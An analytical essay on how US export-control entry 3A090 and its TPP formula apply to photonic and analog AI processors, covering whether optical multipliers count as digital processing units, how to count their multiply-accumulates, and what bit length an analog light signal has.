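- Lithium niobate, the material of several fast multipliers, is not a semiconductor. A film of it on a silicon wafer is still "on" a semiconducting piece. On a quartz wafer it would have to qualify another way, perhaps as a film-type circuit, which the Note to 3A001.a also lists.
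- A chip with nothing but fixed waveguides may have no circuit elements at all, because BIS defines a circuit element as a part of an electronic circuit, such as a diode or a resistor. But such a chip could not change its weights. Once a designer adds heaters or electrodes to tune it, it has electronic parts.
- In a free-space machine such as ACCEL, the detectors and the analog electronics can be an integrated circuit, but a separate light-scattering surface in front of them is hard to describe as one.

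Most of the machines that companies want to sell for data centres are chips or packages of chips, so they pass this test.

### An undefined term

Part 772 does not define "digital processing unit" or "processing unit". The punctuation of 3A090 confirms that BIS was not using a term of art. Double quotation marks on the control list mark a defined term, according to the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations). Single quotation marks in 3A090 mark terms that the entry itself defines, such as 'total processing performance'. The phrase "digital processing units" appears there without quotation marks of either kind, so it takes its ordinary technical meaning.

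The nearest definitions in part 772 are for whole computers. A "digital computer" accepts, stores, processes and outputs data in the form of discrete variables, while a "hybrid computer" processes data in both analog and digital representation. They belong to the computer category of the list and do not govern 3A090, which is in the electronics category. Still, they suggest that "digital" in these regulations refers to how a machine represents data, and that BIS uses "hybrid" for machines that use both representations.

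### The argument that analog optics are outside

The simplest reading takes the change of wording at face value:

1. In the 2022 entry, "digital" and "analog" described separate categories of hardware, each with its own paragraph.
2. In 2023 BIS kept the digital category and deleted the analog one.
3. An optical multiplier represents numbers in analog form.
4. Therefore an optical multiplier is not a digital processing unit, and 3A090.a and .b do not cover a chip that has no other kind of processing unit.

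The deletion of paragraph a.3 is good evidence because it shows that BIS knew how to cover analog hardware. The removal of the photonics example is much weaker evidence, because the same list included multiply-accumulate units and floating-point units, which BIS certainly did not mean to release from control.

Engineers would call an optical multiplier analog because the sum inside the chip remains a continuous quantity until the analog-to-digital converter rounds it. One could argue that it is digital because its inputs and outputs are digital numbers, and in PACE's published experiment each input was a single bit. But under that reading, paragraph a.3 would have covered very little in 2022, since most analog processors meant for a digital computer have converters at both ends.

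The more serious objection is that the argument rests heavily on the word "digital" in a text that BIS did not draft with great care. Under the 2022 notes, an exporter should use the highest rate the manufacturer claims "in a manual or brochure". In the 2023 notes this became "in annual or brochure", and the error was still there in February 2025. BIS may have carried "digital" over from paragraphs a.1 and a.2 without considering what it would exclude.

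### The argument that analog optics are still inside

The opposite reading relies on the surrounding text and on what BIS was trying to do:

1. The note to 3A090 lists neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips covered, and some in-memory processors multiply in analog form.
2. BIS wrote that the new paragraphs "expand the scope of control".
3. An agency that is expanding a control would not silently release hardware that it had named a year earlier.
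4. Therefore "digital processing units" must be broad enough to include analog multipliers.

The note gives examples of integrated circuits the entry can cover, but a chip of a listed type still has to meet the conditions in the entry's paragraphs, including the one about digital processing units. The neural and in-memory processors it lists can be entirely digital, so their inclusion doesn't show that analog chips count as digital processing units. BIS took the note almost word for word from the 2022 entry, which also had a separate paragraph for analog units.

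BIS gives a narrower explanation for the statement about expansion in the next sentence of the preamble. It wanted to control chips that fell below the 2022 parameters but were still useful for training advanced AI, and the new performance density test serves that purpose. The control could therefore become much wider overall and still lose one small category.

The remaining argument for counting a photonic processor as a digital processing unit is based on the rule's purpose, and it has some force. BIS introduced performance density to "prevent technical workarounds", and a chip that escaped control because it multiplied with light would be such a workaround. But the main weakness of this reading is that the word "digital" becomes redundant if analog multipliers count as digital processing units, and the argument from purpose cannot easily overcome that. The word isn't needed to exclude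 an amplifier or a radio chip, which performs no multiply-accumulates and therefore scores zero.

### Hybrid chips and their digital parts

Both arguments so far concern only the optics. Real photonic processors also contain digital logic, and the opening words of 3A090 require only "one or more" digital processing units. Elsewhere in the entry, BIS exempts a package that combines high-bandwidth memory with logic from the memory control if its "dominant function" is processing. Paragraphs .a and .b have no such test, so a chip that does 99% of its arithmetic in analog form could still qualify because it does the remaining 1% digitally.

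Whether a photonic processor counts as a digital processing unit depends on what its digital logic does. A pair of converters is probably not enough, because BIS treats conversion, storage and processing as separate functions in another paragraph of the control list, 3A001.a.14, which covers chips that convert analog signals and also store or process the digitised data. Lightmatter's logic also multiplies the optical results by scale factors. PACE's logic compares each result with a threshold, which is a kind of processing but involves no multiplication. Since TPP counts only multiply-accumulates, one could argue that a circuit that performs none is not a "processing unit" for this purpose, but the text does not settle this.

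If the chip does have a digital processing unit, an exporter has to decide whether the optical operations count towards TPP. The formula's wording favours counting them, because TPP is "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". BIS uses the same phrase in the lower-tier entry 3A991.p, which never mentions digital units, so the phrase cannot be shorthand for digital units there. The removal of paragraph a.4 also supports counting the optical operations. In 2022 BIS expressly added analog and digital scores together, and a single sum over all units would be a natural way to simplify that calculation.

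The history of the phrase, however, supports leaving the optics out. Paragraph a.1 of the 2022 entry covered "one or more digital processor units" with a score "aggregated over all processor units". "All processor units" clearly meant the digital units, since analog units had their own paragraph. The 2023 wording is very similar and may be limited in the same way.

The grammar of 3A090.a is ambiguous. It covers circuits "having one or more digital processing units having either of the following", followed by the TPP thresholds. The second "having" could refer to the processing units, in which case only digital performance matters, or to the circuit, in which case the whole chip's TPP matters. The second reading is better supported, because BIS defines TPP as a total for the integrated circuit and, in the exclusion for chips not meant for data centres, refers to "items" that have a certain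 TPP.

The optics of a hybrid chip probably count, because the current wording of the formula is a slightly better guide than its origins. But the case is close, and the lack of any stated bit length for analog signals weakens it further.

### Three designs compared

Counting the optics can greatly increase a product's score. A hypothetical data-centre product has an optical core that performs 400 trillion multiply-accumulates a second and a digital section that performs 20 trillion at 16 bits. The digital section alone scores 2 × 20 × 16 = 640. If the optics count, and count as 8-bit as they did in 2022, they add 2 × 400 × 8 = 6,400, for a total of 7,040.

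| Design | Analog optics outside | Analog optics inside | Covered through digital parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical core alone, with no digital processing on the chip | No score, outside 3A090 | 6,400, in 3A090.a | No digital unit, outside 3A090 |
| Optical core and digital section on one die | 640, below every threshold | 7,040, in 3A090.a | 640 or 7,040 |
| Optical and digital dies in one package | 640, below every threshold | 7,040, in 3A090.a | 640 or 7,040 |

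An optical core alone is probably excluded under the rule's text, because the chip has no digital processing unit of any kind. Only the argument from the rule's purpose would support including it. This design is also the furthest from current products, since Lightmatter and Lightelligence both rely on digital electronics.

When the optical core and the digital section share a die, the chip meets the opening words of 3A090, but that alone does not make it subject to a licence requirement. The lowest TPP threshold is 1,600 and the digital section scores 640, so the chip needs a licence under 3A090 only if the optics count. If the digital section performed 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second at 16 bits, it would score 4,800 by itself, and whether the optics count would not matter.

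Putting the two parts on separate dies probably makes no difference if they share a package. Two chips bonded to a common base are a "multichip integrated circuit" under part 772, and most such packages also meet the general definition of a hybrid integrated circuit. BIS takes the same approach elsewhere in 3A090, where it divides TPP by the area of "logic dies" (plural) and describes memory and logic in one package as a single "co-packaged integrated circuit".

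BIS explained in the 2023 preamble that 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip, so an exporter does not add up the performance of separately packaged chips on a circuit board. A bare optical die exported before packaging is also a separate item and has to be classified like the optical core alone. If that die is outside 3A090, a foreign company could buy it and add a digital controller from another supplier. PACE's electronics use a 28-nanometre process, so the controller does not have to be an advanced chip.

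### Other entries that could apply

A photonic processor outside 3A090.a and .b may still be controlled, most likely under 3A991.p. This lower-tier entry covers integrated circuits "not elsewhere specified" that perform 8 trillion operations a second or more. It does not require digital units or specify a bit length, so all three imaginary designs would meet it.

Entry 3A001, an older and stricter entry for electronics, has several paragraphs that could fit:

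- 3A001.a.6 covers optical integrated circuits for signal processing that contain a laser diode, a light detector and waveguides. A processor that takes its light from a separate laser does not meet the first of these conditions.
- 3A001.a.9 covers "neural network integrated circuits" and has no performance threshold. Read literally, it would cover a photonic chip built for neural networks, but also a great many ordinary AI chips.
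- 3A001.a.14, the paragraph on chips that convert and process analog signals, applies to 8-bit and 9-bit converters above 1.3 billion samples a second. PACE's 1 GHz clock is below that rate, but several faster laboratory designs exceed it and could qualify if they had 8-bit converters on the chip.

These paragraphs matter more because of 3A001.z, which BIS added in 2023. It covers anything described in 3A001 that also meets the "performance parameters" of 3A090, and it imposes a regional-stability licence requirement similar to 3A090's. If those parameters are only the numerical thresholds, an analog chip could be controlled under 3A001.z without having a digital processing unit. BIS probably did not intend this, because it created the .z paragraphs to deal with chips that fell under two entries at once, after commenters objected to a vaguer catch-all. An older entry for optical computers,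 4A004.c, requires logic elements made of directly coupled optical devices, which a machine with electronics between its layers does not have.

### Who has to decide

The company that designs a photonic processor may have to decide whether it counts as a digital processing unit before exporting anything, because chip factories and packaging companies must presume that advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a. "Advanced" here means made on a 16/14-nanometre process or below, or with non-planar transistors, so the 12-nanometre silicon in Lightmatter's processor qualifies. In 2026 a factory, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, can overcome the presumption if the advanced dies in the package contain fewer than 30 billion transistors in total. Lightmatter's package has about 50 billion, though some may be on dies that are not advanced and so do not count toward the limit.

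Above the limit, the factory needs a statement of the chip's TPP and performance density from an approved or authorised designer. The designer cannot give a TPP without deciding whether to include the optics. If the totals with and without the optics fall on opposite sides of a threshold, the safest course is to ask BIS for a formal classification.

Classification as a digital processing unit is less restrictive for a photonic processor than it was in 2022. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its restrictive review policy for some sales to China with case-by-case review. This applies to commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, subject to further conditions. The hypothetical processor's TPP of 7,040 would be well below the limit, but its maker would still need a licence.

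## How many operations an optical multiplier performs

If the optics of a hybrid chip count towards TPP, the exporter needs to know their MacTOPS, which is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) they perform per second. For a digital chip, this is the number of multiply-accumulate units times the clock rate. An optical multiplier instead has couplers, rings or patterned surfaces, which do not always correspond to single multiplications, so it is usually simpler to start the calculation from the matrix.

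### One MAC per weight

An array with N inputs and N outputs has N² weights and performs one MAC per weight for each list of inputs. If it receives f lists a second, it performs N²f MACs a second.

An array with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and a 1 GHz clock, like Lightelligence's PACE, performs 64 × 64 × 1 billion = 4.1 trillion MACs a second, or 4.1 MacTOPS. At two operations per MAC, that is 8.2 trillion operations a second, just above the limit of 8 trillion in the lower-tier entry 3A991.p. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also based that limit on 2 × MacTOPS since 2023. A 63 × 63 array at the same speed would perform 7.9 trillion operations a second, below the limit.

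Using several colours of light can multiply the count. If eight colours pass through a 64 × 64 mesh and each carries its own list of inputs, the mesh performs 8 × 4.1 = 32.8 MacTOPS. Each colour needs its own modulators and detectors, and the mesh has to treat all the colours alike. In a ring array that gives each input its own colour, the number of colours is N, which the count already includes, so multiplying by it again would count the colours twice.

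*A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (Pappas, Prapas and colleagues, 2025) describes a third use of colours, which is to carry the weights. Sixteen modulators each write one row of weights into the light as a series of pulses. A router then delivers all 16 rows to each of its 16 exits, with each row on a different colour. Each exit splits into 16 branches, and a single modulator on each branch multiplies all 16 rows by an input at once. That makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 products per pulse. At 32 billion pulses a second, the design would perform 131 trillion MACs, or 262 trillion operations, a second. Counting only one product for each of the 256 input modulators would give a sixteenth of that.

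### Why counting components fails

In *The physics of optical computing*, McMahon (2023) credits each photonic component with "≥ 1" operation. He explains in a footnote that the number can exceed one because a component can act on many colours at once, and that it also depends on how one defines an operation and a component. His example is a coupler that splits light evenly, which arguably performs two multiplications and two additions.

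This way of counting gives a much higher total for a mesh. A 64 × 64 matrix needs two meshes of 2,016 interferometers each, plus 64 attenuators between them. Each interferometer applies a 2 × 2 matrix, which takes four MACs, and each attenuator takes one, so the whole device performs 16,192 MACs per list. The user gets only 64 sums of 64 products each, which is 4,096 MACs, one for each weight in the matrix.

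The lower number is the better one to use for TPP. BIS defines the MAC as D = A × B + C, and in a mesh, A and B would be the inputs and weights that the user supplies. The interferometer settings are intermediate values that exist only because of how the mesh works. Digital multipliers also add up many partial products internally, and nobody counts those as separate operations.

Light waves can also carry complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Multiplying two of them takes four ordinary multiplications, so a 64 × 64 mesh that processes complex inputs and weights performs the equivalent of 16.4 MacTOPS at 1 GHz. This higher figure is justified if the chip can set both parts of each input and measure both parts of each output. If its detectors measure only brightness, the user does not get the extra results.

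### The 2022 rule and its factor of two

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 notes had a different formula for photonic and other analog hardware. A computational unit performed 2N−1 operations whenever it updated an output based on N inputs. Each modifiable weight also counted as an input, so an output of the 64 × 64 array had 128 inputs and took 255 operations. Without the weights, the formula would give 127 operations, which matches the 64 multiplications and 63 additions in a sum of 64 products.

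| Method, for a 64 × 64 array at 1 GHz | Operations per output | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 rule, signal inputs only | 127 | 8.1 |
| 2022 rule, signals and weights | 255 | 16.3 |
| 2023 rule, two operations per MAC | 128 | 8.2 |

The 2022 formula assigns about two operations to every input. If the signal and the weight both count as inputs, one multiplication and one addition come to about four operations. The text clearly supports this total for an array with adjustable weights, although an engineer would list only two operations on a datasheet.

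The result also depended on what an exporter treated as one unit. In a ring array, each ring has one signal and one weight, which makes three operations. If the 4,096 rings are separate units and each of the 64 detectors is another unit that adds 64 signals, the total rises to 20.4 trillion operations a second. Even an ordinary digital MAC unit, which BIS listed as an example, has five operations instead of the usual two under a literal reading, because it has three inputs, A, B and C.

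Whether weights counted as inputs mattered for licensing. With the fixed factor of 8 for analog hardware, a chip reached the 2022 threshold of 4,800 at 600 trillion operations a second. At 1 GHz, that took a 388 × 388 array if weights counted and a 548 × 548 array if they did not.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed with a commenter that "there is ambiguity in the TOPS calculation" and acknowledged that the 2022 notes were inadequate for consistent interpretation. The new notes drop the 2N−1 formula and the sentence about weights, and use the MAC as the only unit. The factor of 2 remains, but it is now explicitly a datasheet convention and no longer depends on where the weights are stored.

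### The array needed for 300 MacTOPS

In BIS's 8-bit example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 at 300 MacTOPS. That is a useful target for comparing array sizes, although the bit length of an analog signal is a separate problem. Setting N²f equal to 300 trillion gives an N of about 548 at 1 GHz and about 173 at 10 GHz. A 173 × 173 array reaches only 299.3 MacTOPS, so the table rounds up.

| Lists per second, per colour | One colour | Eight colours, each with its own inputs |
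|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 548 × 548 | 194 × 194 |
| 10 billion | 174 × 174 | 62 × 62 |
| 20 billion | 123 × 123 | 44 × 44 |

A tenfold increase in speed cuts the number of weights needed from about 300,000 to about 30,000, which saves chip area. McMahon gives the example of a silicon-photonic chip with 16,384 pixels on 110 square millimetres. At that density, and with one pixel per weight, the 548 × 548 array would cover about 2,000 square millimetres and the 174 × 174 array about 200. With eight colours at 10 GHz, an array slightly smaller than PACE's would be enough. But such a chip would need fast converters for every colour on every channel, so the main difficulty would be in the electronics rather than the optics.

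### Weights that change slowly

The f in N²f is the rate at which new inputs arrive, but many optical arrays change their weights far more slowly. The nine-input, three-output machine that Meyer and colleagues built processes a billion input lists a second, so it performs 27 billion MACs a second. Reloading its 27 weights takes 62 milliseconds. If every multiplication needed a new weight, the machine would perform about 435 MACs a second.

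The higher figure is the right one for TPP, because BIS asks for the theoretical peak and nothing in D = A × B + C requires B to change between calculations. Electronic chips reuse weights too. McMahon notes that in-memory processors, which multiply inside their memory, often update their stored values slowly, and that this is acceptable when a neural network uses the same weights many times. BIS names these processors among the chips that 3A090 can cover, so it is very unlikely to have meant to exclude hardware just because its weights change slowly.

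Peak MacTOPS is therefore a poor guide to how fast a slow-loading optical array would compute attention, where both matrices change with the text. A GPU with the same MacTOPS could run a language model at a very different speed.

### Weights that never change

A diffractive chip always applies the same matrix, but that matrix can be very large. McMahon gives the extreme example of white paint, which scatters light in a way that multiplies the incoming pattern by a random matrix with more than a million rows and a million columns. Each pattern therefore involves more than a trillion multiplications. By the N²f formula, paint that receives 300 patterns a second performs more than 300 MacTOPS.

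N²f is not a meaningful measure of computing power when nobody can choose the matrix, as is the case with white paint. White paint needs no licence under 3A090 because it is not an integrated circuit.

In the 2022 text, BIS defined a computational unit as having "zero or more modifiable weights", which included units whose weights were all fixed. Only modifiable weights counted as inputs, so a fixed 64 × 64 array scored 8.1 trillion operations, while an adjustable one scored 16.3 trillion.

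The 2023 text does not mention weights, so it is unclear whether fixed optical weights count. BIS refers to "the inputs to the multiply operation", in the plural, which suggests that the hardware receives both A and B, and a shape etched into glass is not obviously an input. But a digital chip with constant weights wired into its logic still calculates A × B + C, and most engineers would say that it performs MACs. The argument for excluding fixed optical weights is somewhat stronger, because a surface that scatters light has no separate multiplier, but it is far from certain.

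Even if fixed weights count, it is unclear how many there are. For example, a surface with 10,000 pixels between 1,000 inputs and 10 detectors applies, from end to end, a matrix of 10 × 1,000 weights, or 10,000 MACs per pattern. Counting in two steps, from every input to every pixel and from every pixel to every detector, gives 10.1 million. The end-to-end count is more sensible for the same reason as in a mesh, but it is about a thousand times smaller, so a designer who wants an impressive figure has little reason to use it.

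### A lens and the Fourier transform

A Fourier transform breaks a signal or an image down into frequencies. Each of its N outputs is a weighted sum of all N inputs, so the transform is multiplication by a fixed N × N matrix. A single lens performs this transform on the light passing through it. *Optical Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) treats this as notionally one step, however many data points the light carries.

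*The Data Conversion Bottleneck in Analog Computing Accelerators* (2023) explains that digital processors split a Fourier transform into separate additions and multiplications and then combine the results. The usual method, the fast Fourier transform, reuses partial sums and needs roughly N log N steps instead of N².

For an image of 1,024 × 1,024 points, N is about a million. Suppose a lens transforms 1,000 such images a second, and each step counts as one MAC. The N² count gives about 1,100 MacTOPS, far above the 300 in BIS's example. The N log N count gives about 0.02. No plausible bit length could offset that difference, so the counting method alone determines whether the lens looks like a powerful AI chip.

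The N log N count also depends on which algorithms are known. In October 2026 OpenAI posted an algorithm that needs slightly fewer steps, although *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) describes it as faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". In November OpenAI proved that the minimum is about N times the square root of log N. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that this applies to linear circuits, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two available values. Ignoring constant factors, the count for the million-point image falls from 21 million steps to about 5 million, even though the lens is the same.

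Ordinary matrix multiplication has the same problem. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Roughly, this means that the minimum number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^2.25, while the standard method takes n³. For n = 4,096, that is 134 million steps instead of 69 billion, again ignoring constant factors, which can be very large. If BIS counted the fewest steps that could give the same answer, a GPU's score, too, would depend on the latest mathematical results.

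BIS avoids this by counting the MACs that the hardware can perform. N log N is therefore the weakest of the possible counts for a lens, because it counts the operations of a different machine. N² is defensible because the light combines every input with every output, but zero fits the wording slightly better because a lens has no weights to load and no unit that calculates A × B + C.

BIS handles similar devices elsewhere on the control list without counting operations. Entry 3A991.e covers fast Fourier transform processors that complete a 1,024-point transform in less than a millisecond. Entry 3A001.c.3 covers devices that use sound waves and light together to analyse, correlate or convolve signals, with no minimum speed. Neither entry clearly covers an ordinary lens, but a time limit for a stated task would be much easier to apply to a lens than MacTOPS would.

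Commercial optical Fourier processors are harder to dismiss than a bare lens, because their users can program them. McMahon describes two lenses with a patterned medium between them. Together they perform a convolution, which applies a small filter to every part of an image. If the pattern is adjustable, the user controls one setting per point, or about a million for the image above. A digital chip that applied a 3 × 3 filter directly would need nine MACs per point, or 9.4 million. With larger filters, the digital count grows towards N² while the optical hardware stays the same. Optalysys (2023), which makes such processors and has an obvious interest in a different measure, rightly complains that a figure in trillions of operations per second doesn't show what kind of operations a system performs.

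### Arrays that are partly empty or short of data

A layer with two inputs and two outputs uses only 4 of the 4,096 weights in a 64 × 64 array, and the rest can be set to zero. The exporter still counts all 4,096, because BIS requires the theoretical maximum and uses the speed for dense matrices. *Performance report and optimized implementation of Weather & Climate Dwarfs* (2019) gives a formula for the loss when an optical Fourier processor splits a full transform of N points into P smaller ones. The processor keeps 1 − log P / log N of its advantage over a digital computer. With a million points and 1,024 smaller transforms, it keeps half, but TPP is not reduced for this kind of loss.

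Some arrays use two optical elements for each weight to represent negative numbers. The exporter should count one MAC for each pair, since the user gets one product. Pappas and colleagues avoided the extra hardware by training their networks to use only non-negative values.

"Theoretical peak" is harder to define when the optics are faster than the electronics. Suppose a 64 × 64 chip has modulators and detectors that work at 40 GHz but converters that work at 1 GHz. The optics alone could perform 164 MacTOPS, but the whole chip can deliver only 4.1. If the converters are on the same chip, 4.1 is the better figure, because every input and result has to pass through them and no program could make the chip go faster. Slow memory does not lower the peak, because the chip could still run at full speed for a short burst with data it already holds.

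If the buyer supplies the converters on a separate chip, the argument for 4.1 MacTOPS no longer applies, and the optical chip's own peak is 164 MacTOPS. Selling the optics separately would therefore raise the count fortyfold, although a chip with no digital processing unit is probably outside 3A090 anyway.

### Which designs have a definite count

The following table applies the competing methods to devices with 64 inputs and 64 outputs that process a billion lists a second.

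| Design | Lowest arguable MacTOPS | Highest arguable MacTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Array with one adjustable element per weight | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Two beams multiplied at 64 × 64 detector pairs | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Mesh of interferometers, ordinary numbers | 4.1 | 16.2 |
| Surface with fixed weights | 0 | 4.1, or more if each pixel counts |
| Lens performing a Fourier transform | 0 | 4.1 |

The 4,096 detector pairs work on 64 lists at once, and each list takes 64 pulses. At a billion pulses a second, they complete a billion lists a second and perform 4.1 MacTOPS, as in the table.

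Detector-based multipliers and arrays with adjustable weights have a definite operation count. A mesh also has one if the exporter counts the weights of the whole matrix instead of the interferometers. Fixed surfaces and lenses have no definite count because the 2023 text is unclear on whether they perform MACs.

### The manufacturer's highest claim

If a design has no definite operation count, the only number available may be the manufacturer's highest advertised figure, which BIS presumes to be the chip's MacTOPS. Photonics researchers and companies have good reasons to publish large figures.

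Pappas and colleagues calculated their peak of 262 trillion operations a second rather than measuring it, because the experiment ran only one path at a time. The team added up the products afterwards in software, so the optics performed A × B and a computer added C. They used fibre components on a bench, so there was no integrated circuit to classify. But if a company built the design as a chip and advertised 262 trillion operations a second, BIS would presumably start from 131 MacTOPS, even if buyers never reached that speed.

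The same paper projects 3,276 trillion operations a second for a 32 × 32 version. Such a forecast should not affect an existing chip's classification, because BIS refers to claims made for the integrated circuit in question.

ACCEL, the diffractive vision chip, is a harder example. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI Analog Chip Claimed To Be 3.7X Faster Than Nvidia's A100* attributes ACCEL's 4,600 trillion operations a second to a simulated processor. Halving that figure gives 2,300 MacTOPS, more than seven times the 300 in BIS's example, for a chip with fixed weights. A research paper probably doesn't count as a manual or brochure, but a company selling such a chip might well repeat the figure in one.

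The manufacturer could still answer that, according to the notes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2 × MacTOPS only "may correspond" to the operations on a datasheet. If the advertised figure counts pixels, couplers or the steps of an equivalent digital algorithm, it is not a claim about MACs. The manufacturer would then have to explain how it arrived at that figure and why the one it gives BIS is so much lower.

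## What bit length an analog light signal has

An exporter calculates TPP by multiplying MacTOPS by two and by the bit length of the numbers the chip multiplies. A beam of light can have any strength between darkness and the laser's maximum, so it has no obvious bit length. At 300 MacTOPS, a chip has a TPP of 4,800 if its numbers count as 8-bit and 2,400 if they count as 4-bit, and this difference can determine whether the chip needs a licence.

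### Five possible answers

A digital circuit represents each bit by a separate high or low voltage, so an 8-bit number takes eight of them and has 256 possible values. In an optical multiplier, the strength of one beam represents the whole number. As Tsakyridis, Moralis-Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Photonic Neural Networks and Optics-informed Deep Learning Fundamentals*, explain, analog hardware uses the full range of a physical variable instead of two levels. Nothing in the beam fixes how many values that range contains. A bit length has to come from the electronics around the optics, from a measurement of the noise, or from the software. There are five candidates:

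- the resolution of the converter that sets the input
- the resolution of the converter that sets the weight
- the resolution of the converter that reads the output
- the effective number of bits, which is the precision left after noise and distortion
- the number format that the chip offers to software.

Bit lengths can differ widely within a single machine. *LightMat-HP* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that multiplies with two modulators in a row. Its input and weight converters have 14 bits and its output converters have 12, but the team considers only 3 to 6 bits of the optical multiplication reliable. The prototype therefore splits longer numbers into pieces of 4 or 5 bits before sending them to the optics. The full design accepts 16-, 32- or 64-bit numbers from software.

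An imaginary chip with the same electronics and 300 MacTOPS could have any of these scores:

| Bit length used | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Input or weight converter | 14 | 8,400 |
| Output converter | 12 | 7,200 |
| Effective number of bits | 3 to 6 | 1,800 to 3,600 |
| Pieces sent to the optics | 5 | 3,000 |
| Software format | 32 | 19,200 |

The software figure is unrealistic because each 32-bit multiplication would take many optical ones, which would lower the rate. The other scores still range from 1,800 to 8,400.

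### What the 2023 definition favours

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the bit length as "the largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation", so it doesn't depend on the output converter or on the effective number of bits, which describes the errors in a result. A digital chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and rounds the answer coarsely still counts as an 8-bit chip. BIS also classifies analog-to-digital converters by resolution in entry 3A991.c, which sets limits on the number of bits and the output rate, with no allowance for noise.

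Under the definition, the bit length is that of the inputs or the weights, whichever is longer. In PACE's published experiment, each input was a single bit, so the bit length of the weights would apply.

It is less clear whether bit length should mean the resolution of the converter or the length of the number it receives. The two often differ because designers use spare converter bits to correct the optics. For instance, a designer might need a 10-bit converter to place 256 levels of light accurately, although 8 bits are enough to represent those levels and the other two would carry no data. In a mesh of interferometers, the converters set phases, which are not the weights the user supplied. The length of the user's number, before any correction or translation, is therefore the better reading.

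This reading is weaker if the buyer can send 14-bit numbers to a 14-bit converter, because the exporter cannot then easily claim that the chip is a 5-bit device on the grounds that the remaining bits are lost in noise. BIS requires the highest TPP among the bit lengths a chip is "designed for", so the score depends on which bit lengths the chip's logic and documentation support. A designer who wants a low score should limit the input length in hardware.

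The bit length also includes the sign. An array that handles 7-bit positive values and obtains negative ones by subtracting two readings lets its user multiply 8-bit numbers. At 300 MacTOPS, leaving out the sign bit would lower the TPP from 4,800 to 4,200.

The definition does not work for a vision chip that takes light directly from a scene and has its weights etched into a surface. Neither the light nor the weights were ever digital numbers, so there is no bit length to report.

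### How engineers measure effective bits

Engineers calculate the effective number of bits (ENOB) from the ratio of the signal's power to the power of the noise and distortion. Analog Devices' *How to Calculate ENOB for ADC Dynamic Performance Measurement* (2019) gives the formula, with the ratio in decibels:

effective bits = (signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio − 1.76) / 6.02

The constants 6.02 and 1.76 assume a perfect converter, whose only error is rounding. Each extra bit halves the rounding error, which reduces the error's power by a factor of four, or 6.02 decibels. The 1.76 comes from comparing the power of a full-range sine wave with the power of evenly spread rounding errors. Eight effective bits need 6.02 × 8 + 1.76 = 49.9 decibels, so the signal must have about 98,000 times the power of the noise. Four bits need 25.8 decibels, or about 380 times.

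The number of effective bits depends on how fast the device runs. The Analog Devices note reports tests of a converter sold as 24-bit. In one setting, it achieved 24.6 effective bits at 1.9 samples a second, slightly more than the nominal 24, and 17.2 at 64,000 samples a second. Slower sampling lets the converter filter out more noise.

Photonics researchers also use several formulas to convert error into bits. In *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication*, a 6% error corresponds to 4 bits, because 1/0.06 is about 2⁴. Zhou and colleagues add one bit for the sign and count almost the same error as 5 bits. Tsakyridis and colleagues divide by √12 as well, which brings their formula close to the one for converters. For positive numbers and an error of 6% of the full range, their formula gives 2.5 bits. On a chip with 300 MacTOPS, 5 bits would mean a TPP of 3,000 and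 2.5 bits a TPP of 1,500, which is below every threshold in 3A090.

*Inverse-designed meta processing units for multi-task near-field photonic computing* (2026) calculates bit length another way, from how closely a device reproduces its target matrix. The designs use a 3-bit grid of settings, but in simulation they match their targets to within 2.24% on average, which the paper converts to 5.48 bits. A device's effective bit length can therefore be higher than that of its settings, as well as lower.

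### Each extra bit takes about four times the light

Even with perfect electronics, light is noisy because it arrives as separate photons at random moments. Engineers call this shot noise. If a detector receives 100 photons on average, the count typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100), or 10% of the signal. With 400 photons, it varies by about 20, or 5%. Adding one bit of precision means halving the relative error, which takes four times as many photons.

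The converter formula gives the same result. Hamerly and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio of their design is proportional to the number of photons per MAC, so four times the photons adds 6.02 decibels, which is one bit.

Tsakyridis and colleagues estimate the laser energy that shot noise makes necessary for a single MAC with b bits. For an ideal detector and a laser that turns 20% of its electrical power into light, they get

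energy ≥ 3.85 attojoules × (2ᵇ − 1)²

The minimum energy for an optical MAC is about 870 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule) at 4 bits and 250,000 at 8 bits. The paper uses 46,000 attojoules for an 8-bit digital MAC and assumes that digital energy grows in proportion to the number of bits. On those figures, light needs less energy than digital hardware up to 6 bits and more from 7 bits, before counting any converters.

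Large arrays can use less light per multiplication because only the final sum has to be precise. *Optical Transformers* (2023) reports that doubling the number of products in a sum ideally halves the photons needed for each one. The experiment with less than one photon per multiplication added up about half a million products. At 0.001 photons per product, about 500 photons reach the detector, enough to keep shot noise near 4.5%. The rule of four still applies to the sum, so two more bits take 16 times the light.

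Effective bits are an awkward measure for export control because they depend partly on the laser's brightness. Many photonic chips take their light from a separate laser, so a buyer could raise the precision by installing a brighter one. An exporter could also lower the measured precision by testing the chip with a dim laser. Neither change affects the bit length of the digital inputs.

### Precision in recent experiments

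Most recent machines have reported bit lengths between 3 and 10. The table also includes the programmable mesh from *LightIN*, which multiplies matrices of up to 4 × 4, and the 16 × 16 chip from *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*.

| Device | Conditions | Reported bits |
|---|---|---|
| LightMat-HP prototype | Single products | 3 to 6 |
| Zhou and colleagues' multiplier | 10 million samples a second | 9 |
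| The same | 40 billion, with distortion corrected | 7 |
| The same | 128 billion, with partial correction | About 6 |
| LightIN | Small matrices | 6.22 |
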